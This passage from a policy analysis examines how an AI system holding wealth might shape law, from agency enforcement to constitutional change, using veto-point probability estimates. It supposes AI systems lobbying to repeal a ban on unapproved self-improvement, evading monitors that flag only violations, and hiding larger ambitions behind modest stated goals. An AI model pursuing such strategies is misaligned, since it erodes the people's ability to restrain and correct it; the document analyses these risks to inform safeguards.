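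Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue, but expect such measures to serve "mostly as stopgaps". Companies would look for ways around them, and countries that adopted them could fall behind those that didn't. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) favors taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. A legislature could easily tax an AI-held fortune while it was small and unpopular, but might not dare to once the budget depended on it.

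### From enforcement to the constitution

Money has achieved different things at different levels of law:

| Level | What money has achieved for humans | What has limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Meetings with the officials who decide, and perhaps some dropped cases | The next administration can reverse the decision |
| Regulation | Narrow rules and grants, mostly when few people were watching | Statutes, courts and rival experts |
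| Statute | Tax breaks and other special provisions, and help in blocking bills | Votes in both chambers, parties and public opinion |
| Rules on political money | Lawsuits that removed several limits | Judges who must already agree |
| Constitutions and courts | A ban on new wealth taxes in California, and help for like-minded judges | Voters, and the difficulty of amending the federal Constitution |

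While it lasts, a change in enforcement can be as useful as a change in the law. The SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase even though Congress had not changed securities law, probably more because of Trump's election than the industry's money. An AI system that faced an inconvenient rule could try to get the same result by persuading one agency not to enforce it, but the agency could resume enforcement as quickly as it stopped.

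Cheap expert labor would probably help most with regulation. American agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments on proposed rules. An AI system could submit a detailed technical argument on every rule that affected it, including those that no human group had time to read. But agencies can act only within the powers Congress gives them, so these comments would mostly change the details of rules.

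Statutes are much harder to buy. Spending $3 million in favor of each of the 538 energy policies Kang studied would have cost about $1.6 billion. By her estimates, that would have produced about a quarter of one extra law on average if none of the policies would otherwise have passed. If all of them would otherwise have passed, spending the same sum in opposition would have stopped about six. These estimates depend on her model, but they suggest that even a huge budget would do little to get ordinary legislation passed and somewhat more to block it.

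The rules on political money are a more promising target because one successful lawsuit can remove a limit everywhere at once. An AI system could easily pay for such cases, and AI legal work would make them cheaper. But the money would achieve little unless judges agreed, and federal judges serve for life. Voters can also tighten the rules, as Montana's did when they passed Initiative 194 to stop companies from spending on elections. If the initiative survives in court, it would also bind a company run by an AI system.

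Constitutional change offers the most lasting protection. Billionaires obtained it in California with Proposition 42, which needed only a simple majority of voters. A federal amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states, so 13 states can stop it. No evidence from human political spending suggests that a donor could buy that much support against serious opposition.

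### Why "it will stay within the law" is a weak limit

Designing AI systems to follow the law, which Kolt calls legal alignment, is one way to make them safer. It would usefully rule out theft, fraud and bribery. But Kolt also warns that AI agents will be "a core user of law and contributor to law". If an agent can help change a law, it can end up doing what the law used to forbid without ever breaking it.

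Suppose Congress bans AI systems from improving their own capabilities without human approval, one of the duties Salib and Goldstein propose. A law-abiding system stops improving itself. It then pays for studies of the ban's drawbacks, supports legislators who oppose it and asks for an exemption for medical research. Eight years later, Congress passes a broad exemption, and the system starts improving itself again. It never broke the law, so a monitor that looked only for violations would not have flagged it.

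Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a reply to Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that wherever humans draw the line, a system that wants to cross it will look for ways to do so secretly "or how to get the rule changed". Barnett answered that well-chosen rights would leave most AI systems better off cooperating. That could well keep them from violence, but they could still lobby, since lobbying is peaceful. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett predicts that AI systems with different goals from ours will pursue them by "advocating for legal rights".

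A ban on political spending by AI systems would deal with part of this problem, because a law-abiding system couldn't pay for a campaign to repeal the ban, though humans who profited from AI still could. Salib and Goldstein would also set penalties by how much a violation helped the system gain power, since there may be no immediate harm to measure. Another option is to train AI systems not to try to weaken the laws that restrain them. Their restraint would then no longer depend on which laws were in force, but humans would have to get the training right.

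The best reply to this worry is that changing the law is hard for anyone. A federal bill has to pass the House, usually win 60 votes in the Senate, get the president's signature, survive in court and then find an agency willing to carry it out. If an AI system had a 60 percent chance of success at each of these five stages, and the stages were independent, its chance of getting through all of them would be about 8 percent:

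0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

In reality, the stages are related, and a party that controls Congress and the White House can clear several of them at once. But evidence from human politics supports the general point. Policy didn't change over four years on 58 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, and the crypto industry couldn't get its broader bill through the Senate in September 2026 despite its very large election fund.

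The same obstacles protect whatever law already exists, though, and there is still very little law on what AI systems may do with wealth. People who want new restrictions would have to get them through all five stages, while an AI system that preferred the current rules would need to win at only one. If the AI system had a 60 percent chance of winning at each stage, its opponents would have a 40 percent chance. If the stages were again independent, it would stop a new restriction about 99 percent of the time:

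1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

Even if supporters of restrictions on AI-held wealth had a 60 percent chance of winning at each stage, they would fail about 92 percent of the time. Veto points are therefore a good defense against AI-held wealth only if the restrictions pass before the wealth can be used to stop them.

### An AI system with modest goals

An AI system may not want to rewrite the law. Assadi imagines a paperclip maximizer that works, invests its wages and spends them on paperclips. It would need courts that enforce its contracts and a legislature that doesn't confiscate its savings, but it would have no particular reason to care about immigration, schools or who is president.

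The evidence on human money is most encouraging for an owner like this, because money is more effective at defending existing law than at changing it, and more effective when the owner has allies. Supporters of Proposition 42 spent $159 million, less than 2 percent of the $10 billion a year in the earlier calculation, and won partly because ordinary voters wanted to protect their own savings. The measure would probably help a company run by an AI system as much as any other, so an AI system could support similar measures without asking for special treatment. It might not have to spend anything, since human billionaires would pay for the campaign anyway.

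People would also have less reason to fight such a system if they believed its goals were modest. They could not easily check this, and a system with larger ambitions would have a strong reason to begin with the same request.

Protecting wealth can also matter more as the wealth grows. If a protected fortune grows by 5 percent a year in an economy that grows by 2 percent, its size relative to the economy doubles about every 24 years. The AI system wouldn't need any new law during that time. Later voters might want to tax the fortune once it became very large, but the law would no longer let them.
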